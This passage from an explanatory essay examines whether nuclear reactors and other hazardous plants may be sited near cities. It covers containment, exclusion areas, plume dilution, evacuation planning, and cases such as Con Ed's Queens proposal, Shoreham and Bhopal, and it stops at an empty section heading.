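# Siting powerful technologies near population centres: distance, containment and the question of adequacy

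## The dispute and the argument from containment

On December 10, 1962, Consolidated Edison (Con Ed), New York City's electricity company, asked the federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for permission to build the world's largest nuclear plant on the Queens waterfront, less than two miles from Times Square (The New York Times, *New York's Nuclear Future That Might Have Been*). According to Time magazine, the company's engineers said the dome over the reactor would contain the most violent explosion possible inside it. If they were right, there seemed little reason to build the plant in the countryside instead.

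Siting a hazardous facility means choosing where to build it, and therefore how many people will live near it. The dispute is over whether builders may put such a facility near many people once engineers judge its containment good enough, or should keep it away from them anyway in case the engineers are wrong. The question has the longest history with nuclear reactors, but it also arises for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and, more recently, for advanced AI systems, where the meaning of "distance" is much less obvious.

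### Keeping the hazard in, or keeping people away

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. In a reactor, the hazard is mostly the used fuel, because splitting uranium atoms produces highly radioactive fragments called fission products. Con Ed planned to load 113 tons of uranium oxide as fuel. The fission products harm nobody outside the plant as long as they stay inside it.

A reactor's neighbours can be protected by distance or by engineering. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* calls these "remote siting" and "engineered safeguards". During the 1960s utilities pushed to build closer to their customers, and the NRC's predecessor as regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), came to rely less on distance and more on engineering. It kept an informal ban on sites inside cities but was open to suburban ones.

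Containment, in the broad sense, means the engineered barriers meant to keep a hazard inside a facility when something goes wrong. In a power reactor, these include sprays that cool the core, filters that trap radioactive gas, and a heavy, often domed building that encloses everything else. The source term is the amount, kind and timing of the material that gets past these barriers in an accident.

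The exclusion area is the land around a reactor that its operator controls, and nobody may live there except under that control. NRC's *Siting Considerations Related to Population for Small Modular and Non-Light Water Reactors*, a 2017 staff draft, explains that American rules set the area's size by radiation dose. Analysts assume a release and place the boundary far enough out that a person standing there for any two hours would receive no more than 25 rem. The rem is a unit of dose that allows for the radiation's effect on the body. From 1961 the AEC's limit for radiation workers averaged 5 rem a year, so 25 rem is five years' allowance. Beyond the exclusion area lies a low population zone, where few enough people live that officials could warn and instruct them in time. Its outer edge is set so that someone there would receive no more than 25 rem from the entire passing cloud. A town of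 more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as that edge, so if the zone ends at three miles, the town may start at four.

These distances are calculated on the assumption that containment will work. Better containment means a smaller source term, which reduces the land required. A boundary sized this way therefore offers weak protection if the containment fails.

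The NRC therefore applies a separate test that ignores the plant's design. Under its 2014 staff guidance, the population should average no more than 500 people per square mile over any radial distance out to 20 miles. That allows roughly 40,000 people within five miles of the reactor and 625,000 within 20.

In engineering, "defence in depth" means relying on several barriers so that no single failure causes harm. Everyone in the dispute accepts this principle, but they disagree about whether empty land is one of the barriers a plant needs or only a substitute for barriers that early engineers did not yet know how to build.

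### The four premises

The argument from containment goes like this:

1. Engineers have identified the worst accident worth planning for.
2. Containment keeps the release from that accident below the accepted limit at the site boundary.
3. Containment does not fail from the same causes as the accident.
4. Once each neighbour's risk is below the limit, the number of neighbours does not matter.

So the plant may stand in a city.

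The fact that accidents happen does not refute the argument, because it does not depend on perfect containment. The AEC never promised that there would be no accidents. To grant a construction permit, it required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the proposed site "without undue risk" to the public.

Premise 1 depends heavily on what counts as "worth planning for". Somebody can always imagine a worse accident, so designers choose one that is severe but still believable and build the plant to withstand it. This is the design-basis accident, called the maximum credible accident in the early 1960s. Designers leave anything worse out of the analysis because they think it too unlikely. If they have drawn that line in the wrong place, the analysis will cover the wrong accidents even if it contains no other errors.

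Premise 2 is a calculation and is the easiest of the four to check. Analysts estimate how much material leaves the fuel, how much of that leaks from the building, how the wind carries it and what dose a person at the fence would receive. Experiments can test most of those steps separately.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the argument needs premise 3. Suppose a severe accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and containment fails 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the yearly chance of a large release is 1 in a million. If the accident itself breaks the containment, the chance is 1 in 10,000, the same as with no containment at all. A single event or flaw that defeats several barriers together is called a common-cause failure. By 1967 an AEC task force had concluded that a melted core could defeat several barriers in this way.

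Premise 4 is about what a safety standard is for, so engineering cannot settle it. Premise 4 covers only individual risk, the yearly chance that one person at a given place is killed or harmed. One argument for this is that the standard treats a resident of Queens the same as a farmer living equally close to a rural plant if both face the same small chance, and it seems strange to tell her that her risk is unacceptable because she has so many neighbours. But a yearly risk of death of one in a million means one expected death every thousand years among a thousand people, and one every year, on average, among a million. Many of these deaths would also happen at once. Societal risk, the chance of accidents that harm many people at once, depends on how many people live nearby, which premise 4 leaves out.

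### The argument from distance

People can want distance even when they think the containment is good. The NRC took this position in 1996, when it revised its siting rules. It expected the next generation of reactors to meet its health goals with an exclusion distance as small as 0.1 miles, and it wrote that building one closer to a dense city than its practice allowed "would pose a very low risk to the populace." It still kept its policy of siting reactors away from cities, citing defence in depth.

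On its face this is odd. If the risk is very low, why pay to make it lower? The reasoning that makes sense of it can also be set out in steps:

1. An estimate of risk covers the failures that somebody has thought of.
2. Some failures will be ones that nobody thought of, and engineers can neither design against those nor put a reliable number on them.
3. Distance reduces the harm from a release whatever caused it.
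4. A wrong estimate costs more where more people live.

So builders should keep some distance even where the estimated risk is low.

How seriously to take this depends on how often competent engineers miss something important, which they sometimes do. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's Idaho test site tested emergency cooling, the system that should flood a reactor core when its normal water escapes, on a small, electrically heated mock core. Unexpectedly, steam pressure blocked the incoming water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break that had drained the vessel, without reaching the core. NRC historians caution that the mock-up was a poor likeness of a power reactor (its core was nine inches long, against 144), so the test did not show that real systems would fail. But it did cast doubt on the methods engineers were using to predict how real systems would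 behave. The AEC had already issued construction permits for 38 reactors of more than 515 megawatts between 1963 and 1969, when operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less.

The expected yearly harm from a mistaken safety analysis is *e* × *q* × *N*, where *e* is the yearly chance of a large release that the analysis missed, *q* is the chance that such a release harms any given neighbour, and *N* is the number of neighbours. Nobody knows *e*, but *N* is in the census. The NRC's density guidance allows about 40,000 people within five miles. Time put "millions" within a few miles of the Queens site. If that means two million within five miles, the same mistake, with the same *q*, would harm fifty times as many people there as at a site with 40,000. Choosing a less populated site therefore reduces the expected harm even if nobody has found the mistake.

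### What each side has to prove

The proponent of the city site has more to prove, since all four premises have to hold. The hardest part is showing that the analysis covers enough of the possible accidents that the risk from those it omits would be small even with a city's population exposed. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, conceded to Congress in 1967 that nobody could demonstrate that a reactor accident would never release fission products to the environment. A proponent can fairly reply that no technology, including dams and chemical works, meets that standard, and that the question is how much assurance is enough. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's committee of outside safety experts, had told Congress in 1956 that deciding when the hazard is acceptably low "is a matter of competent judgment."

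That is true but uncomfortable, because it makes the outcome depend on who is judging. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it.

The advocate of distance has a different difficulty. Unforeseen failures are possible with every technology at every distance, so if that possibility alone ruled out a reactor two miles from a city, it would also rule out one twenty miles away, and it therefore cannot help in choosing a site. The advocate has to show that extra miles would substantially reduce the harm, that unforeseen releases are likely enough to justify the added distance, and that some distance is sufficient.

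The NRC's figure of 500 people per square mile is one such stopping point. It looks like a convention, because both the density and the 20-mile radius are round numbers, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory averaged over ten miles instead when it later studied particular sites for small reactors. The guidance seems to exclude only a modest amount of land. NRC staff cite an Oak Ridge screening in which the density guidance alone excluded about 8 percent of the area of the continental United States, though the excluded places are those with the most customers. The NRC can still approve a denser site on safety, environmental or economic grounds.

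### Why anyone wants a reactor nearby

The simplest reason to build a plant close to its customers is that it needs no long, costly transmission lines. Con Ed wanted to build in Queens because the site was, in the words of the writer Richard Hunt, "the center, where the power lines converge" (quoted in Urban Omnibus' *A Question About Tomorrow*). Developers today are drawn to the sites of retired coal plants for the same reason, and some of these sites are close to dense populations.

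Cleaner air was the more attractive argument in public. A reactor gives off no smoke or fly ash, and coal plants were doing a lot of damage to city air in the 1960s. This is a reason to prefer uranium to coal, but little reason to put the reactor in the city. A reactor at Indian Point, thirty miles north of New York, where Con Ed already had one, could spare the city the same smoke if somebody paid for the transmission line. The compactness of the fuel likewise makes a city site practical but not necessary. Time reported that a two-year supply would fit in the space of an average living room.

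Supplying heat is a better reason for building nearby. Steam and hot water cool as they travel, so a factory or heating network that uses a reactor's heat needs the reactor close by. The NRC staff name industrial heat as one use that could bring new designs nearer to people. Skilled staff are also easier to hire where people already live, though this probably matters more to a laboratory than to a power station.

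Apart from heat, then, most of the case for nearness is financial, but the expense of distance can also affect health. If the cost of a long transmission line keeps an old coal plant running inside the city, people there continue to breathe its smoke because the reactor is far away, and a fair assessment would count the harm to them.

American policy has moved back and forth between the two arguments. In the table below, the entries for 1956 and 1967 are based on the NRC's history, those from 1975 to 1996 on its staff draft, and the last on Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

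| Year | Turning point in reactor siting |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The AEC grants a conditional permit for an advanced reactor within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo, despite its safety committee's doubts |
| 1962 | Con Ed applies to build in Queens |
| 1967 | An AEC task force reports that a core meltdown could breach containment |
| 1975 | NRC staff issue their first guidance on population density around reactors |
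| 1979 | An NRC task force recommends siting requirements that do not depend on plant design |
| 1980 | Congress directs the NRC to separate siting from design |
| 1996 | The NRC revises its siting rules and keeps the policy of building away from dense populations |
| 2026 | The NRC proposes to allow denser sites where an assessment of societal risks and benefits justifies them |

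## What distance does, and how it is lost

Moving a reactor away from a city protects people in three ways. A release thins out as it travels, so people farther away receive smaller doses. It also takes longer to reach them, which gives them more time to leave or go indoors. And fewer people live in the countryside, so fewer are in its path. A site far from a city doesn't always offer all three protections. There may be a crowded town downwind, or the few neighbours may all depend on the same road out.

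The first American siting rule put all of this into a single number of miles.

### The square-root rule

In 1947 the AEC set up a panel of outside experts, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, to examine the hazards of the government's own reactors. The early ones had no containment buildings, so distance had to do most of the work. The committee's formula for the radius of the exclusion area was

R = 0.01 × √P

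where R is in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The formula is usually credited to the committee's 1950 report, WASH-3, but two NRC historians, Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, write that the committee had it by 1948.

The committee assumed that half of the fission products would escape in a cloud. It allowed for weather and evacuation time, then drew the boundary where a person would receive 300 roentgens (roughly 300 rem) over the whole body, a dose that can kill without medical care. The committee was therefore very pessimistic about the size of the release, but it accepted a dose twelve times the 25 rem in today's rules.

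A ten-megawatt reactor produces 10,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so its boundary is one mile away. A modern plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3,000,000 kilowatts. The square root of that is about 1,732, which gives a radius of 17.3 miles.

A circle of that radius covers about 940 square miles, nearly the land area of Rhode Island, and the operator would have to control all of it. Building bigger plants would not save land, because the radius grows with the square root of power. The area therefore grows in direct proportion to power, at about 0.3 square miles for each megawatt of heat.

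The committee expected that people could still be at risk just outside the exclusion area. It described a surrounding "hazard area" where people could live, but which should contain no large or industrially important population centre. It gave no formula for the hazard area's outer edge because wind, terrain, water and earthquake risk differ from site to site, and even from one side of a reactor to the other.

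The rule suited a government that owned large tracts of desert, but not a utility that needed to build near its customers. In 1955 McCullough, Mills and Teller, three members of the committee that succeeded the panel, accepted in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* that most power reactors would have to stand near their customers. But they warned that even an accident that killed nobody might force the evacuation of a large city and the abandonment of a major watershed. They did not say how far away a reactor should be to balance these two considerations, and put their hopes in safer designs and gas-tight buildings.

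Engineered safeguards eventually replaced nearly all of the 17 miles. By 1974, AEC staff had found that an exclusion distance of 0.4 miles, enclosing about half a square mile of land, was usually enough (Belles, Flanagan and colleagues, 2019, *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations*).

### How a release thins out

Meteorologists estimate dilution with a formula for a plume, the stream of material that the wind carries away from a release. For a steady release at ground level, the concentration at ground level directly downwind is

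χ/Q = 1 / (π × u × σy × σz)

Here χ (chi) is the concentration in the air, for example in grams per cubic metre, and Q is the release rate in grams per second. The ratio χ/Q applies to a release of any size. The wind speed, u, is in metres per second, and a faster wind spreads the same material through more air. σy and σz (sigma-y and sigma-z) measure, in metres, how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. Both grow with distance, and faster in turbulent air.

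Analysts read the two sigmas from curves named after the meteorologists Frank Pasquill and Franklin Gifford. The table uses rounded values from those curves for two kinds of weather.

| Weather | Distance | σy | σz | χ/Q (seconds per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night, wind 2 m/s | 1 km | 34 m | 14 m | 0.00033 |
| Clear night, wind 2 m/s | 10 km | 270 m | 46 m | 0.000013 |
| Overcast, wind 5 m/s | 1 km | 68 m | 32 m | 0.000029 |
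| Overcast, wind 5 m/s | 10 km | 530 m | 130 m | 0.00000092 |

Moving from one kilometre to ten cuts the concentration by a factor of about 26 on the clear night and about 32 on the windy, overcast day. But the weather matters nearly as much as the distance. Someone ten kilometres away on the clear night breathes almost half the concentration that someone one kilometre away breathes on the overcast day.

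Mazuzan and Walker describe a 1957 AEC study, WASH-740, that modelled the escape of half the fission products from a hypothetical reactor about thirty miles from a major city. With the reactor, release and distance held constant, estimated deaths ranged from zero to 3,400, depending on the weather and the size of the particles.

The plume formula also exposes a weakness in the square-root rule. If dose is proportional to the reactor's power, a boundary that grows with the square root of power is right only if dose falls with the square of distance, so that ten times the distance means a hundredth of the dose. On a clear night, the plume thins by a factor of only 26 over the same increase in distance. The rule may therefore have put the boundaries of large reactors too close for a ground-level release on such a night, even though its assumptions about the release were pessimistic. The formula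 is crude, because it assumes flat ground, a steady wind and a cloud that neither rises nor sinks. A hot cloud that rises well above the ground would do less harm nearby.

Some of the radioactivity dies away during a long journey, but the mixture as a whole decays slowly. McCullough and colleagues give a formula in which the heat from fission products, a fair guide to their radioactivity, is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the time since shutdown. By that formula, a cloud that leaves one hour after shutdown and arrives two hours later has lost only about a fifth of its radioactivity.

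### Why explosives are easier to site

In a crude comparison, McCullough and colleagues likened the hazard of a reactor to that of making explosives and virulent poison under one roof. They judged the explosive hazard to be minor for people off the site. It is also much easier to handle with distance than the poison.

Explosives engineers set safe distances with the formula

D = K × W^(1/3)

where D is the distance, W is the weight of the charge and K is a constant that depends on how much damage is tolerable. For houses, American military rules have used a K of about 40, in feet and pounds, for charges of tens of thousands of pounds. The cube root of 64,000 is 40, so a charge of 64,000 pounds needs 40 × 40, or 1,600 feet. A charge of 8,000 pounds, one eighth as large, needs 800 feet for its blast alone, though flying debris can demand more. The cube root appears because the energy of a blast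 spreads through a volume of air, and doubling the distance makes that volume eight times as large.

If reactors had followed the same law, starting from one mile for ten megawatts, a 3,000-megawatt plant would have needed 6.7 miles instead of 17.3. That would still take a lot of land, but perhaps it would have been expensive rather than impossible.

Blast also has a definite range, unlike fallout. Beyond some distance the pressure is too weak to break a window, and the danger is over within seconds. McCullough and colleagues calculated that a reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat, less than a tenth of a modern plant's output, would make about 100 kilograms of fission products in a year. Spread evenly, this material would bring a layer of air one kilometre deep and a thousand kilometres on each side up to the daily exposure limit then in use. No accident would mix it so evenly, but the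 figure gives a sense of how much air it takes to dilute a reactor's contents to a harmless level.

### What dilution does not do

Whether dilution reduces the total harm depends on how harm rises with dose. Radiation sickness has a threshold of roughly 100 rem received over a short time, below which few people fall seriously ill. Diluting a cloud enough to cut the dose from 500 rem to 20 therefore saves lives.

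Cancer may be different. Radiation regulators generally assume that the risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose (the linear no-threshold model). A common estimate is about five fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem (the number of people multiplied by their average dose in rem). If 10,000 people receive 10 rem each, the total is 100,000 person-rem and the estimate is 50 deaths. If the cloud spreads until 100,000 people receive 1 rem each, each person's risk is a tenth as large, but the total dose and the expected number of deaths stay the same.

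In the plume table, the cloud on the clear night becomes about eight times as wide between one and ten kilometres. Over evenly populated country, it therefore passes over about eight times as many people per kilometre of travel, each exposed to one twenty-sixth of the concentration. Their combined exposure per kilometre falls by a factor of only about 3.3. This reduction comes from the plume's upward spread, because sideways spread only moves material from some people to others.

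The linear model is an assumption that is hard to test at low doses, because the extra cancers it predicts are too few to pick out among the ordinary ones. If there is a threshold for cancer too, dilution below it prevents harm altogether. If there isn't, distance reliably reduces the total number of cancers only when it puts fewer people under the cloud. A cloud from a site thirty miles from one city and surrounded by suburbs would be diluted by the time it reached the city, but it would still pass over many people.

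An average population density can also obscure a concentration of people in one direction from a plant. A 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories, which Belles and colleagues summarise, surveyed the population around existing reactor sites. The highest average density within 20 miles of any site was 710 people per square mile, but when the researchers divided the circle into sixteen wedges, the density in one wedge reached 4,500. If the wind carries a plume into that wedge, the empty land on the other side of the plant does not protect the wedge's residents.

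### Time to leave

A draft table for the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) first formal siting rule gave three distances for a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat: 0.7 miles to the edge of the exclusion area, 13.3 miles to the edge of an "evacuation" area, and 17.7 miles to the nearest city. The older square-root formula would have required an exclusion radius of 12.2 miles for the same reactor. The new distances therefore let people live on most of the land that the old formula would have put under the operator's control, provided they could evacuate. The AEC later renamed the evacuation area the low population zone.

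Replacing empty land with evacuation zones made distance a less dependable barrier. Empty land protects people even if nobody responds to an accident, but an evacuation zone works only if somebody notices the accident, decides to act and warns the residents, and the residents have somewhere to go and a way to get there. Residents can't judge the danger for themselves because, as McCullough and colleagues pointed out, human senses cannot detect even a lethal level of radioactivity.

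The two-hour dose limit at the exclusion boundary also depends on people leaving, so it protects someone who leaves quickly better than someone who stays all day.

People get away in time if

w + x/u > c

where w is the warning they have before the release begins, x is their distance from the plant, u is the wind speed and c is the time it takes to clear the area. Suppose it takes four hours to empty a town ten miles away. A wind of two metres per second brings the cloud there in about two and a quarter hours, so the town needs an hour and three quarters of warning before anything escapes. At five metres per second the cloud arrives in 54 minutes, and the town needs more than three hours. Ten extra miles are worth little if they hold enough people to block the road.

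The Sandia researchers found that emergency action could greatly reduce early deaths and injuries. An exclusion area of a mile or two could help considerably in smaller accidents, but for the largest releases, an exclusion area would do little to prevent early health effects unless it was very large. Planning for a severe accident therefore had to extend well beyond the site boundary.

The United States adopted its present emergency zones in 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. For large reactors there are two:

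- Within about 10 miles, officials plan to protect people from the passing cloud by evacuating them or telling them to stay indoors.
- Within about 50 miles, officials plan to keep contaminated food, milk and water from reaching people.

The planners chose ten miles because they expected that beyond that distance, doses from most accidents would be too low to call for evacuation. They expected immediately life-threatening doses from the worst meltdowns to occur mostly inside the zone. They claimed that officials could extend the ten-mile plan if people farther out also had to move. Evacuation also has its own dangers, especially for hospital patients, as the one around Fukushima in 2011 showed.

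People also do not always follow the plan. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but about 140,000 people left from within fifteen miles, according to later survey estimates. Planners call it a shadow evacuation when people leave without being told to, and the extra traffic can fill the roads that the people closest to the plant need.

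### Shoreham

The dispute over evacuation closed a finished plant on Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company built its Shoreham reactor on the island's north shore, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. The site was remote compared with the one proposed in Queens. But the island narrows to the east, and its bridges and tunnels are at the western end. Anyone east of the plant would have to drive past it to leave the island by road.

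In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, resolved that no plan could evacuate the area safely. Governor Mario Cuomo refused to approve a plan over the county's objection. The company finished the plant in 1984 and wrote its own evacuation plan, which gave its employees work that police would normally do. Opponents questioned whether employees such as meter readers could direct tens of thousands of frightened drivers.

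The NRC let the company run the reactor at low power for tests. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could license a plant even if state and local governments would not take part in planning. It reasoned that in a real emergency officials would do their best to protect the public, whatever they had said beforehand. That is probably true, but police will not carry out a plan as well if they have never rehearsed it.

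In 1989 the company settled, agreeing to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar and close it before it had run commercially. The NRC granted the plant a full-power licence that year, but the company never used it. The plant had cost more than $5 billion, and the island's electricity customers paid for much of that.

The county's objection did not depend on the containment being poor, because an evacuation zone can be one of the barriers only if somebody is able to evacuate it. Supporters of the plant saw the objection as a political veto presented as a safety finding, and the company and the county never agreed on how long an evacuation would take.

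### When people move in

The population around Shoreham had also grown while the company was planning and building the plant. Suffolk County had about 670,000 people in 1960 and nearly 1.3 million in 1980. A reactor lasts for decades, and its operator controls only the land inside the site boundary, so other people decide whether to build houses beyond it.

The AEC saw the problem early. Its general manager, Kenneth Fields, told Congress in 1956 that designers would have to consider how the population around a site might grow. Two years later a commissioner, John Graham, asked what future growth should mean for a small reactor proposed at Elk River, Minnesota. Mazuzan and Walker report that the safety committee replied that growth was hard to predict, but that the reactor's engineered features would reduce the danger to a larger population. The committee was relying on containment to make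 up for distance the site might later lose.

American guidance has since shortened the period over which its population density figures apply. According to Belles and colleagues, the 1975 version set a figure of 500 people per square mile when a plant started up and 1,000 over its whole lifetime. The 2014 version, as the NRC staff quote it, keeps the figure of 500 but applies it only at approval and for about five years afterwards. A site can therefore meet the test and the population around it can still grow for the next half-century.

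The worst example of a hazardous plant with people living beside it is Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a storage tank holding about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very poisonous liquid. The water set off a reaction that heated the tank, and most of its contents escaped as gas. Managers had shut down the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool, and the flare that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service.

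The plant stood on the northern edge of Bhopal, and by 1984 poor families had settled in huts right up against it. The city had grown from about 385,000 people in 1971 to about 670,000 in 1981. The gas that escaped was heavier than air, so it stayed close to the ground and thinned more slowly than the plume formula predicts. A light wind carried it to the nearest huts within minutes, while people were asleep. Few of them knew what the plant made or what to do when gas escaped, and many ran in the same direction as the cloud. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher.

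At Bhopal, thousands of people lived in the path of the gas. It had little room to thin out before it reached them, and they had no useful warning. A wider buffer when the plant was built would have helped only if someone had kept it empty.

Governments can try to preserve distance through planning law. The European Union's rules on major chemical hazards are named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The first directive, in 1982, dealt mainly with the plants themselves. The 1996 version added land-use requirements, which remain in the 2012 version now in force. Member states must control where new hazardous plants go, how existing ones change, and what others build near them, so that suitable distances are kept over the long term. The directive does not specify the distances, and it does not cover radiation hazards, so nuclear plants fall under other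 rules.

In Great Britain the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, draws consultation zones around major chemical sites. Many are based on the yearly chance that a person at a given spot will receive a "dangerous dose", which would cause nearly everyone severe distress and might kill the most vulnerable. The inner zone ends where that chance falls to 10 in a million, the middle zone at 1 in a million and the outer zone at 0.3 in a million.

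When somebody applies to build inside the zones, the regulator's advice depends on who would use the building. It will generally accept an ordinary workplace even in the inner zone, because the workers are fit adults whom an employer can organise. It advises against most new housing in the inner zone, but not in the middle zone. It advises against a typical school in both the inner and middle zones, and against a very large school or hospital in any of the three zones. The local council makes the final decision and can overrule the advice, though it seldom does. The method usefully considers how quickly people could get away as well as how far away they are.

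Planning controls of this kind come too late for houses already built. In September 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France, and killed about 30 people. The factory was built well outside the city in the 1920s, but Toulouse had since grown around it. France responded in 2003 with a law that lets the authorities buy out or expropriate homes near the most dangerous plants. This is expensive, and keeping the land clear would have cost much less decades earlier.

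Local governments also have reasons to allow building closer to a hazardous plant. A new housing estate brings in taxes every year, while the accident that would make it a mistake will probably never happen. The plant itself provides jobs, and its workers want to live nearby. Keeping land empty means disappointing landowners for as long as the hazard exists, and at a reactor site the hazard may outlast any council's memory of why the land was kept empty.

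### Holding less of it

Another answer from chemical engineers is to keep less of the dangerous material. The British engineer Trevor Kletz made the case in a 1978 paper, *What you don't have, can't leak*, four years after leaking cyclohexane exploded at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Kletz argued that his profession had put too much effort into controlling large stocks of hazardous chemicals and too little into asking whether it needed them.

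The pesticide plant at Bhopal stored methyl isocyanate in tanks for convenience. The chemical was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and used up in the next. A plant that uses an intermediate as fast as it makes it may hold kilograms instead of tens of tons. Chemists could also make the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate by combining the ingredients in a different order.

Keeping a smaller stock of hazardous material on site reduces the harm an accident can do, even if containment fails or more people have moved nearby. It also helps with accidents nobody predicted, which is the main attraction of distance. The usual objection is that it may only move the hazard. A factory that replaces one big tank with daily deliveries has less to leak on site but puts more lorries carrying the same chemical on public roads. An alternative process may also have its own dangers, such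 as a more poisonous starting material.

Reactors are harder to improve in this way, because generating power produces fission products. McCullough and colleagues suggested removing them continuously while the reactor ran, which would require liquid or gaseous fuel. They also recommended choosing materials that could not react violently with one another, such as uranium oxide instead of uranium metal in a water-cooled core. Choosing such materials removes one thing that could drive fission products out of the building, though it does not reduce the stock of them.

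The other possibility is to build smaller reactors. Under the square-root rule, a 300-megawatt reactor needs a radius of 5.5 miles instead of 17.3. Ten of them on separate sites would need the same total area as one large plant, but an accident at any one could release only a tenth as much material. Ten on a single site have that advantage only if they do not fail together. Continuous removal has a similar limitation, because the fission products taken out of the reactor have to be stored, and the store must also be sited at some distance from people.

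## Engineered containment and the accident it is designed for

A power reactor always holds a large stock of fission products, so a builder who cannot buy miles of empty land has to keep that stock inside the plant. Containment does this with several nested barriers.

In a water-cooled reactor, the fuel is uranium oxide, a ceramic that traps most fission products as long as it stays solid. Engineers seal it in thin metal tubes, called cladding, which hold the gases that seep out of the fuel. The tubes stand in a pressure vessel with steel walls several inches thick, and pumps push water through the vessel and a closed loop of pipes to carry off the heat. The containment building, a shell of steel or steel-lined concrete, encloses the vessel and most or all of the piping.

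The containment building has almost nothing to contain in normal operation, but it is needed when a pipe in the cooling loop breaks. The water in the loop is far above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only under pressure, so after a break much of it flashes into steam and fills the building within seconds. Valves close the pipes that run through the wall. Nozzles under the roof spray cold water, which condenses the steam, lowers the pressure that would push radioactive air out through any gap, and washes some of the iodine out of the air. In many plants, fans also draw the air through filters, where fine fibres catch particles and charcoal catches iodine.

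No building of this kind is completely airtight, because it needs doors for people and openings for hundreds of pipes and cables. Operators measure the leak rate by pumping air into the building and watching how fast the pressure falls. This rate, given as a percentage of the building's contents per day, is used to calculate how far away the neighbours must be.

### West Milton

West Milton, New York, less than twenty miles from the city of Schenectady, was one of the first sites where the AEC accepted steel containment instead of distance. In the early 1950s General Electric was building a prototype there of the reactor for the submarine Seawolf. The coolant was liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

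The government owned about 3,900 acres, or six square miles, at West Milton, which was probably too little under the square-root rule. Seawolf's engines delivered about 15,000 horsepower, or 11 megawatts. If no more than a third of the reactor's heat became motion, the reactor produced at least 33 megawatts of heat. The rule then required a radius of at least 1.8 miles, which meant more than ten square miles of land even if the site was a circle centred on the reactor.

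The solution was to put the reactor inside a steel ball 225 feet across. In July 1953 General Electric (1953) released a photograph of one of the last plates going into place. The ball weighed 3,850 tons and enclosed nearly six million cubic feet of air. The large volume was useful because hot gas puts less pressure on the wall when it has more room to expand.

Two years later, Alco Products' *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor* (1955) made a similar case for a small reactor near Washington. Alco's engineers calculated that "any possible accident" could release at most 7.4 million British thermal units, about as much energy as burning sixty gallons of petrol. A steel cylinder 60 feet high and seven-eighths of an inch thick would contain all of that energy. Engineers can size such a shell by ordinary methods, but only after someone has decided which accidents are possible.

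### The maximum credible accident

By the early 1960s regulators had settled on "credible" instead of "possible". The AEC staff report *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), which engineers usually call TID-14844, explains how analysts picked the maximum credible accident. They listed the accidents they could foresee at a plant, estimated the consequences of each, and then postulated one whose hazard no other credible accident in the plant's lifetime would exceed.

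For water-cooled reactors they usually arrived at the same sequence:

1. A major coolant pipe breaks right across.
2. The water flashes into steam and leaves the core.
3. The fission products go on giving off heat although the chain reaction has stopped.
4. The emergency systems that should flood or spray the core fail, or deliver too little water.
5. The fuel melts, and some of the fission products escape into the building.

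This accident is severe, and DiNunno and colleagues thought even the clean break of a large pipe extremely unlikely. But they assumed that the accident would destroy only the cladding and the coolant system, and that the containment building would survive and keep leaking at its normal slow rate.

They acknowledged two difficulties. A regulator has to judge a site early in a project, before the designers have settled many of the details that affect what could go wrong. It is also inherently hard to name an accident that represents a reasonable upper limit. They added that working through accidents this way often showed engineers how to guard against them.

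### The 1962 rule

The AEC proposed its first formal siting rule in February 1961 and received 34 formal comments. Many objected to a worked example in the appendix because its numbers made the rule inflexible and because it put too much weight on isolation, leaving little room for engineered safeguards as a substitute. The AEC removed the example and published it separately as TID-14844. It then adopted the rule, known as 10 CFR Part 100, in April 1962.

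According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962), an applicant had to assume a release from the core, a leak rate that it could demonstrate and the weather at its site, and use these to calculate the exclusion area and the low population zone. The nearest sizeable town had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the zone's outer edge. The 1962 rule limited the dose at both boundaries to 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine.

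The thyroid had its own limit because the gland collects iodine, so someone who breathes a radioactive cloud can receive a much larger dose there than in the rest of the body. The AEC took the 25 rem figure from a recommendation on the dose a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime in an emergency. It used both figures as reference values for comparing sites, on the understanding that a serious accident was extremely improbable, and insisted that neither was an acceptable dose for the public.

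The AEC's reason for requiring extra distance to a town bears directly on premise 1. It admitted that accidents worse than the ones it usually postulated were conceivable, and it wanted some protection for people in large centres, where evacuation might not be feasible. So the rule did provide some protection against a badly chosen accident. But the AEC defined the distance to a town as a multiple of the low population zone's radius, which is itself calculated from the chosen accident. A smaller estimated release therefore shortens both distances. For very large cities, the AEC said only that a greater distance "may be necessary".

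### From the core to the fence

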